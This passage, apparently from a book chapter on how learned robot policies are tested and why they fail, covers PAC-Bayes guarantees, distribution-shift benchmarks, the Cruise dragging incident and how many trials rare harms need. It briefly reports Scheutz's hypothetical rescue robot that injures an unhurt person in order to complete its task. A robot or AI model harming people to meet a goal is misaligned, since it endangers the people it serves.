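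Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that all histories are equally likely. Under that assumption, the past has no bearing on the future, so nothing can learn. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a tutorial by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, likewise concludes that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded. Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers a different assumption must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his own assumption and has not done so.

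They do accept a weaker result, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm is therefore biased towards some kinds of situation. But they point out that many standard algorithms also take as input a class of rules to search, which developers can choose for each job. Learning theory can then show that the algorithm does about as well as that class allows. This guarantee is enough to justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite, though it doesn't show that the developers chose a good class.

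This also makes the robot makers' task look less hopeless than Marino and Tamburrini suggested when they compared it to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who think that particular facts support particular inferences, so inductive reasoning doesn't need a general proof that nature is regular. On this view, the makers of the home robot don't have to solve the problem of induction. They can look for evidence that, for example, their cameras work as well in customers' flats as in the test flats. Such evidence is fallible, but they can collect it and find out if they were wrong.

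### Guarantees for robot policies

Since 2018, researchers have obtained usable numbers for whole robot policies with a newer branch of the theory, PAC-Bayes. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treated each environment, such as a room full of obstacles, as one example and the robot's whole run through it as one prediction. Their training procedure produces a probability distribution over policies, P, and the robot draws its policy from P at random. The developers must fix a starting distribution, P₀, before they see any data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

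expected cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of training environments, and the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. If the developers start with 50 equally likely policies, KL is at most ln 50, the same ln|H| as in the finite-class formula. For a neural network, KL can be far smaller than the logarithm of the number of possible networks, so this bound can be informative when the finite-class formula is not.

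In the experiments, a run cost 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence:

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Same vehicle | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Same vehicle | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping new objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
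| Small drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000, all simulated | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |

For the vehicle, the gap between the guarantee and the measured result shrank to just over one percentage point as the training data grew. The penalty for moving away from P₀ also reduced overfitting. The same grasping network trained without the penalty succeeded on only 78.0% of the new objects.

The drone flights are weaker evidence than the simulations. A drone with a true success rate of 75% would succeed 18 or more times in about 9% of such tests. The drone that was flown also had no obstacle sensor. Motion-tracking cameras located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer on the ground calculated what a sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested the drone's steering but not its ability to detect obstacles.

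Because the bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1, it can take harm into account. For the home robot, suppose a missed person (99 units of harm) has a cost of 1 and a needless stop has a cost of 1/99. If the makers choose among 50 detectors and the chosen one makes no errors in 1,000 random movements, the tighter version of the bound, which Majumdar and colleagues used for their final figures, would let the makers be 99% confident that the expected harm is below 1.25 units per movement. A robot that always stops causes 0.95 units per movement, so even a perfect record over 1,000 movements would not guarantee that the detector is safer than always stopping. If the worst possible harm is 999 units, as with the boiling kettle, the same record guarantees only that the expected harm is below 12.6 units.

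Ren, Veer and Majumdar extended the method to robots that learn from demonstrations in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020). They collected the demonstrations in a simulator, improved the policies there, and ran the manipulation policies on a real arm without further training.

More recent work uses the theory to improve training, without guaranteeing a success rate. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. On the hardest simulated task, hanging up a tool, the new training raised success from about 40% to 74%. On a task that required passing an object between two arms, success fell from 76% to 70%, although the network removed noise better. The theory bounds the error in removing noise, and a policy can reduce that error without completing more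 tasks. Yeganegi and colleagues also shrank the KL term by a factor of at least 10,000 to make training work, so the quantity they minimised is not a valid upper bound even on the noise error.

The real robot succeeded in all 200 runs, which consisted of 20 planned movements repeated ten times each. The arm did not use its sensors to correct itself during a movement. The result shows that the arm can repeat a movement reliably, but it is much weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in new situations.

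### What the new guarantees still assume

Majumdar and colleagues calculated the training cost by simulating the robot in each environment, so their guarantee covers a real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes getting round this by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a range that very probably contains the policy's real average performance. The real trials must still come from the kinds of environment where the robot will work.

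The bounds also need independent examples. A thousand images from one flat are closer to one example of a flat than to a thousand. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review that covers PAC-Bayes methods, therefore treats how the data were generated as central to any meaningful guarantee. Conformal prediction, which some runtime monitors use to set their alarms, has a similar weakness.

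The hardest assumption to meet is that the robot will work in environments from the same distribution as its training. Majumdar and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a version of the bound that allows for a limited shift in the distribution. They trained the simulated vehicle among mostly thin obstacles and tested it among thicker ones. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the vehicle succeeded in about 91.8% of its runs. The guaranteed rate for the original obstacles was 93.0%.

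To use this version, the makers need an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had defined both distributions. A manufacturer would have to know how much its training flats differ from all the homes its customers will ever live in. If a few of those homes contain something that could never have appeared in the training data, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

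## Why do robots that pass their tests fail in use?

Most tests, like the guarantees of learning theory, rest on the assumption that a robot will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training. This assumption fails in a home because furniture, light and people change, and a robot that keeps learning changes too. Even in a room where nothing else moves, the robot's own actions can take it into situations its training data don't cover.

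### Small errors that grow

If a robot arm moves slightly too far to the left, its next camera image shows the table from a slightly different place, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph doesn't change the next photograph it gets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation learning breaks the usual assumption of independent examples, because a policy's actions influence its later inputs. A skilled demonstrator seldom strays off course, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back.

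Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator reached. If every step with a wrong action counts as one faulty step, then

expected faulty steps ≤ T²ε

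With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 2.5 faulty steps per run. In the worst case, an average error rate of 0.001 could mean a 5% chance of error at the first step and none later. If that first error takes the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that it never recovers, all 50 steps are faulty, which averages 2.5 per run. If the chance of error is the same at every step, the first error usually comes later and fewer steps are faulty, about 1.25 on average. A robot that always recovered immediately would average Tε = 0.05 faulty steps per run, or one in every 20 runs. Doubling the task to 100 steps doubles the average for immediate recovery to 0.1 but quadruples the worst case to 10.

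Some tasks reach the T²ε bound, so no better bound holds for all tasks, though it doesn't predict how any particular robot will perform. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the robot itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. It is small if a person could correct the mistake within a few steps, as with a spoon laid crooked. After a mistake that nobody can undo, such as tipping over a kettle, u can be as large as T, and uTε is then no better than T²ε.

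Developers need to know the error rate in the situations the robot reaches, but a test on held-out demonstrations measures it in the situations the demonstrator reached. The demonstrator's movements determine every image in such a test, so the robot never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Developers can avoid this by having the robot run the whole task, as Majumdar and colleagues did when they counted each run as a single example. They can also ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the robot reaches, as in the training method DAgger.

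These bounds treat each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few buttons. But a joint angle can take any value, and a learned policy will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can lead to large errors even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. In some of these systems, a smooth policy without randomness makes larger errors in operation than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, at an invented growth rate of 10% per step, an error of 1 mm reaches about 12 cm after 50 steps.

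In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the learner cannot tell which one it is in. Each system has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert. However the learner imitates the experts, it destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors grow in that system.

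Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a difficult system of this kind. Doing nothing or choosing actions at random gave larger errors than any learned policy at first but smaller ones in the end, because the errors did not accumulate. Plain imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions in a row before observing the system again. This practice, called action chunking, is common in robot learning, but it can delay a robot's response to people nearby. If the home robot takes ten actions a second and carries out eight in a row, it ignores new images for 0.8 seconds, and the woman could put her hand in the way in that time.

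Better data can also help. If the demonstrations are spread out enough, even plain imitation avoids the rapid growth, provided the demonstrator's own actions keep the system stable. But if the system may be unstable by itself, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out the rapid growth. A standing humanoid is unstable in this sense because it falls over if its motors do nothing. Figure trained its balance network by trial and error in simulation, so this result does not apply to that network. The theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are among real tasks.

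### What changes in the scene do to success rates

Most evidence on how vision-language-action models handle distribution shift comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed in over 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the objects moved too slightly for a person to see. A policy can therefore score close to 100% by memorising the training scenes.

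Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and made seven kinds of change to the scenes, one at a time. Three of the models had these success rates:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position and angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Noise and blur in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
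| Arrangement of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

Changes to the main camera's position and the robot's starting pose mattered most. A person would hardly notice either change, but both alter how the camera image relates to the joint movements the robot must make. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot, because its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same when the main camera moves. Without the wrist camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of runs when the main camera was moved.

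Newer models do better, but the same two changes still lower their success rates most. One of these models, MCF-Proto, expresses its movements relative to the scene in front of it instead of in coordinates fixed to the room. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that it had a success rate of 98.3% under changed lighting, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones. Its failure rate was therefore about six times as high after the changes.

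Developers can train robots for changes they know about. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports that its model's average success rate rose from 73.1% to 82.7% when the developers added LIBERO-Plus scenes to the training data. These figures are probably a little too high, because the developers evaluated the model every 10,000 training steps and reported the best result. The gain is also little evidence of how the model would handle changes missing from the training data. LIBERO-Plus is a limited test too, because none of its seven changes gives the robot a new task, as *APT* (2026) points out.

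All these tests took place in simulation. In a trial in unfamiliar homes, Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded 56% of the time, which suggests that real rooms are difficult too. But the trial doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the new surroundings. To measure that, Figure would have to run the same tasks in familiar rooms.

### Cues that happened to work

A policy can learn to rely on something that happened to accompany the right answer in training. If the cup was always on the left of the table, a policy that just reaches left works as well as one that finds the cup, but it fails when the cup is somewhere else.

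Several models seem to have learned rules like "reach left". Fei and colleagues found that adding extra objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success rates. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units. The newer π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, while the two older models never did.

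The individual failures show more clearly what the models had learned. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup and told the model to pick up the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they removed the object altogether, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle used to stand. When they replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

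In the table above, rewording the instruction did fairly little harm. OpenVLA-OFT was robust to rewording largely because it ignored the words, rather than because it understood them well. Its success on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the arm tended to go for the original object.

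A policy like this could be dangerous in a kitchen. If the home robot has learned to reach for the spot where the cup usually stands, it will reach there even when the woman's hand is in that spot. It may also carry on when she tells it to do something else. Neither benchmark measured such harm, since both count only whether the robot completed the task.

### Tests with many changes

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of change and vary their strength. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, using 13,400 runs per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% in ordinary runs to 40–63% in disturbed ones. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success to a third of its normal rate on average. This matters for home robots because people and furniture often block their cameras.

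Success in ordinary runs was a poor predictor of success under disturbance. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA each succeeded in 95% of ordinary runs, but their success rates fell to 57.4% and 49.7% under disturbance. The models also had different weaknesses. Adding a distracting phrase to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several other models kept over 60% of theirs. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal rate under mild motion blur but only 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength. A manufacturer who tested only mild blur would see little difference between these two models.

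Conditions in real homes rarely change one at a time. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, altered six conditions in 400 simulated situations: the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the motors and the wording of the instruction. They tested each change alone and then all six together. With mild changes, the model VLA-JEPA failed in 52 of the 400 combined runs. In 39 of those 52 situations, it had passed all six separate tests.

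A robot can also pass a combined test after failing a separate one. With changes of medium strength, OpenVLA-OFT failed the combined test in 54 situations where it had passed every separate test, and passed it in 55 where it had failed at least one. These differences nearly cancelled out, so its overall success rate moved by only a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the separate tests had predicted the combined one well, even though the outcome differed in 109 of the 400 situations.

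Chance may explain part of the VLA-JEPA result, because that model uses random numbers to choose its movements and might fail on a second attempt at the same situation. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the evaluation and got similar rates, but chance alone would also produce similar rates each time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the OpenVLA-OFT result, because they do not list that model as random. Testing every combination of changes is difficult, since six kinds of change allow 63 combinations even before anyone varies their strength. The experiment tested only all six changes together, so it cannot show which pairs or triples caused the failures.

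### Parts that make different assumptions

Even when every part of a robot has passed its own test, the parts may not work together. Suppose different teams trained the home robot's person detector and its movement planner. The detector's developers assume that each movement is short, so they make it check for people only once, just before the arm moves. The planner's developers assume that the detector keeps checking during a movement, so they let the planner choose sweeping movements that last four seconds. If the woman reaches across the table two seconds into one of these movements, the robot does not check for her, even though both parts are working as they did in their tests.

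The ETHICBOTS researchers called this the "inter-module consistency problem" in a 2008 case study. Engineers face it in any complicated machine and usually deal with it by writing down what each part may expect from the others. This is harder with learned parts, because some of the assumptions are in the training data and nobody has written them down. A team that retrains the planner on faster movements may not realise that the detector depended on slow ones.

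A vision-language-action model has fewer separate parts, but it still depends on sensors that report where the arm is and on motors that carry out its commands. When Chen and colleagues added errors to the reported position of the gripper, the models kept 39% of their normal success rate on average, and when they delayed the commands, the models kept 48%. Delaying commands harmed every model more than dropping some of them. The models had learned to work with a certain timing, and a slower computer or network could disrupt that timing even if the model itself stayed the same.

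### People who get used to the robot

The woman will also behave differently after living with the robot for a while. At first she may step back whenever the arm moves. After several months without an accident, she may stop bothering and lean across the table while the robot clears it.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the detector misses her in 1% of the movements made while she is in reach. At 50 such movements a week, it misses her about once every two weeks. If she becomes more relaxed and is in reach during 200 movements a week, it misses her about twice a week. The number of dangerous errors has quadrupled, even though the detector's miss rate is still 1%. Its miss rate may also rise if the training images contained few people leaning over a moving arm. A short trial before the sale would not reveal this, because the people in it would still be cautious.

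A robot's appearance and speech may encourage misplaced trust. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz draws on human-robot interaction experiments to argue that a humanlike body or fluent speech probably leads people to assume other human abilities, such as background knowledge. Someone who asks a robot for a glass of water and gets a polite answer may assume it knows not to swing a kettle over her lap.

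### Robots that learn after the sale

A robot that keeps learning in the customer's home can pick up new errors there. Scheutz lists three ways such learning can go wrong, using the example of a program meant to learn to find faces in pictures. The program may learn the wrong thing, such as how to find people instead of faces. It may learn incompletely and miss faces in certain kinds of light. Or it may learn more than anyone wanted, such as how to guess people's sexual orientation.

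Owners who teach a robot by talking to it also cause problems, because they give imprecise instructions, leave out steps and sometimes refer to the wrong object. Human learners correct most of these mistakes without noticing, because they share the teacher's background knowledge. Scheutz mentions that nobody explaining a kitchen task would think to warn against walking towards people with a knife pointed at them. If the woman teaches the home robot to "clear everything off the table", it may also take away her glasses and her heart pills.

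The same chapter gives a more extreme example, a rescue robot that must find wounded people in collapsed buildings. It finds somebody unhurt, cannot report the person as wounded, and so injures them to complete its task. Scheutz admits that this seems "almost comically bizarre", but argues that it is hard to prevent unless somebody tells the robot which actions are forbidden. He reasons from imagined cases and doesn't measure how often owners mislead their robots. Even so, his argument about gaps in instructions is more persuasive than the rescue example, because it assumes only ordinary teachers and not a perverse plan by the robot.

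Mistakes can also spread between connected robots that share what they learn, so a bad lesson in one flat could change the behaviour of robots in thousands of others. A manufacturer can test each update before sending it out, or freeze the policy entirely. A frozen policy cannot pick up new errors from the owner, but it keeps the errors it had when the robot was sold.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously hurt.

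Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Exponent found that the car's collision-detection system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise gave the American road safety regulator the same explanation when recalling 950 cars in November 2023. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a minor side impact, but this car should have stayed where it was because a person was underneath it.

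A second error was that the software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent reported that one of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop.

A learned component may have caused the dragging, but this is not certain. Self-driving cars normally use trained networks to recognise people in camera images, so a learned component probably failed to recognise the woman's legs. The published findings do not establish whether the collision detector was learned or written by hand. Cruise had intended the car to pull over after some collisions, but doing so was dangerous here because the decision relied on the collision detector's wrong result. A correct record of where the woman was could have exposed the mistake, but the car did not have one.

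The situation was also very rare. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without a software change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have had at most a 10% chance of including such a collision.

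## How much testing would show that harmful errors are rare?

A company could easily have believed its cars were safe from collisions like Cruise's after they had driven a million miles without one. A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more trials, and when the harm is rare, the number needed is very large.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of a harmful error in every trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a harmful error with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

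1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a harmful error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A robot with a higher error rate would complete n trials without a harmful error less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that this particular robot has a 95% probability of being safe.

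A hundred trials without a harmful error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. For a home robot making 1,000 movements a week, that would be 30 harmful errors a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the makers need about three million movements without a harmful error, which would take one robot 58 years. To show the same limit for how often the detector misses a person who is there, they can count only the 50 movements a week made with somebody in reach, so testing would take about 1,150 years.

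These are minimum figures. A single harmful error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the makers would then need 4.7 million movements. Even a good robot, with a true rate of one harmful error in ten million movements, has a 26% chance of making at least one in three million movements.

A large fleet collects evidence much faster. Robots in 10,000 homes would make three million movements in about two days, but the test would expose customers to the risk it was supposed to rule out.

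### How far a car has to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took the rates for human drivers in the United States in 2013 and calculated how many miles a test would need:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
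|---|---|---|---|
| The cars' rate is no higher than this, if none occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars' rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the time, Google's 55 driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. They also pointed out that the standard set by human drivers changes over time. The death rate on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely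 because cars had improved.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will have them too. On his reading of the RAND graph, a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could then finish the test in a year.

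This requires much less driving, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more dangerous on average than a human driver's. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after hitting her, and seat belts and airbags do not protect against that. The home robot's makers would face the same problem if they counted every time the arm touched somebody. They would collect evidence sooner but still have to find out how often a touch leads to an injury.

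### Waymo's record

The smallest of the RAND mileage figures for deaths is now within reach. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its moving cars made contact, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction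 of 95%. A count of 3 is small and therefore uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% interval is 8.8, still far below 58.

The evidence is thinner for single cities. Three of them had no crash with a serious injury or a death, and the rule of three shows how much each clean record is worth:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
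| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure. Austin is borderline, because the more usual two-sided interval would have an upper limit of about 0.18. The Atlanta record is compatible with a crash rate more than 50% higher than the human one. When Waymo first reported on Atlanta, it calculated that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes over the same distance (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). A driver with that average would have no such crashes 30% of the time.

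These data are not yet enough to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the RAND minimum of 275 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

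The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the result doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive, sober driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for injuries that police never hear about. Without this adjustment, the reduction in crashes with injuries would still be roughly 75%, instead of 82%.

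Outside checks are limited. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to 56.7 million miles, but it was Waymo's own research. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars, but it worked with Waymo, so this isn't an independent check either. Outsiders can at least repeat the crash calculations, because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash by the report it had to file with the American road safety regulator.

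### How researchers test robot arms

Tests of robot arms are much smaller. Researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting because a person usually has to put the objects back after every attempt, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, as *RoboLab* (2026) explains. With 100 trials, it is still about 10 points. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

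Recent papers often report these margins. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, and the paper gives an interval of 66% to 93% for the success rate. But an interval accounts only for the uncertainty included in its formula. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three versions of each policy, saved at different points in training, with 20 attempts per task, and reported the best one. The paper notes that this biases the success rates upwards. If all three versions have a true success rate of 50%, the best will score nearly 60% on average.

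Large benchmarks don't necessarily do better. RoboArena has compared policies in thousands of runs at seven institutions, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticises it for giving neither intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by adding trials. In an ordinary statistical test, they fix the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. If the result is unclear and they run ten more trials and test again, they become more likely to find a difference that is due only to chance. If they test the data five times at evenly spaced intervals, a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm grows to about 14%.

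Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP that lets researchers comparing two policies check the results after every trial. The researchers choose the largest number of trials they can run and an overall risk of wrongly declaring one policy better, say 5%. STEP divides this risk evenly among the trials. For every possible pair of success counts, it calculates in advance whether to stop and declare one policy better or continue testing.

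When one towel-folding policy succeeded in 92% of attempts and another in 56%, STEP could end the test after 19 attempts by each instead of the planned 50. Smaller differences take more attempts to detect. Two well-known vision-language-action models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, and 100 attempts by each were not enough for STEP to establish which was better. If those were the true success rates, a reliable answer would take up to about 500 attempts by each model. A later method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives partial credit for how far the robot got, and needs up to 70% fewer trials than a test whose length is fixed in advance.

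Snyder and colleagues call the danger of an overconfident conclusion "epistemic risk", apparently without reference to the Naples researchers. The term fits because people who test a robot also draw conclusions from a limited sample.

The Toyota Research Institute set a higher standard with the 1,800 real-world trials in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Each policy attempted each task 50 times under each condition. The evaluators did not know which policy they were watching, the order of the policies was random, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped people put the objects back in the same places. The study warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Its own uncertainty intervals do not account for the fact that training the same network again on the same data could produce a better or worse policy.

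Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. Misjudging runs at that rate matters little when the success rate is near 50%, but the mistaken verdicts would far outnumber harmful errors that occur once in a million runs. Staff could easily overlook an arm passing close to somebody's hand, though they would be unlikely to miss an injury.

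All these methods compare how often robots complete a task, but they don't make small tests informative about harm. If a robot harms nobody in 50 trials, its rate of harmful errors could still be nearly 6%.

### When trials are not independent

Suppose the home robot's makers run their three million test movements in 20 flats. One flat in 50 has a mirrored wardrobe, and the detector regularly misses people in those flats. There is a 67% chance that none of the 20 test flats has one. In that case, the robot would pass the test and then endanger people in 2% of its customers' homes.

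The test has only 20 independent trials, one for each flat. Even if the detector never fails in them, up to 14% of flats could contain something that regularly makes it fail. To bring this below 1%, the makers would need a clean result in about 300 flats, chosen at random from those where the robot will work. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes. If a trial of that size caused no harm, up to 10% of homes could still contain something that regularly leads to harm.

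Published tests have the same weakness. The 50 attempts at folding a towel used five starting positions, ten times each. They are good evidence about those five positions but much weaker about towels lying some other way. *Physical AI* mentions that a shared set-up, a shared operator or running a robot continuously can also link trials. Waymo's data come from cities with hardly any snow, so more miles in the same places won't show how the cars perform in a blizzard.

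Developers can use simulation and stress tests to look for difficult conditions. This finds faults sooner, but the failure rate in difficult cases is not the rate in ordinary use.

### What happens after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested, so a strict tester would start again from zero after every update. Suppose the makers run 100 test robots, which take 30 weeks to make three million movements, and update the policy every four weeks. Each version then makes at most 400,000 movements before it is replaced. Even if testers see no harmful errors in those movements, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 in a million.

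Waymo adds up the miles from all its software releases. It argues that separate figures for each release would rest on too few miles, that recent releases account for a growing share of the total, and that researchers also routinely group different manufacturers' emergency brakes. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how the service has affected road safety so far, which is Waymo's stated purpose, but it gives weaker evidence about the newest release. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 0.8 crashes with a serious injury or a death, so a release that was no safer than human drivers would get through its first week without such a crash about 43% of the time. Waymo uses separate checks to approve each release.

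The earlier record supports the approval process, provided that the process stays the same. But each release then counts as only one trial. After twenty safe releases in a row, up to 14% of the releases the process approves could still be unsafe.

For a part as simple as the person detector, the makers can carry over more. An updated detector misses somebody only if the old one would have missed them too, or if the old one would have reported a person and the new one reports nobody. So

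new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + P(old = person, new = nobody)

The makers can estimate the last term by running both detectors on stored camera images, without moving an arm near anyone. Suppose the old detector had no misses in its three million movements, and the new detector never changed "person" to "nobody" in three million other images. Each term is then below one in a million with 95% confidence, so the new detector's miss rate is below two in a million with at least 90% confidence.

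A useful update will change some reports, for instance so that the arm no longer halts for coats. If it removes five needless stops per 1,000 movements, people have to check about 15,000 changed images to make sure that nobody is in them. Checking them is tedious, but much quicker than another 58 robot-years of testing.

The argument holds only if the stored images come from the kinds of homes where the robot works and the rest of the robot stays the same. If the update also makes the arm swing faster, a miss that used to be harmless may now break the woman's wrist.

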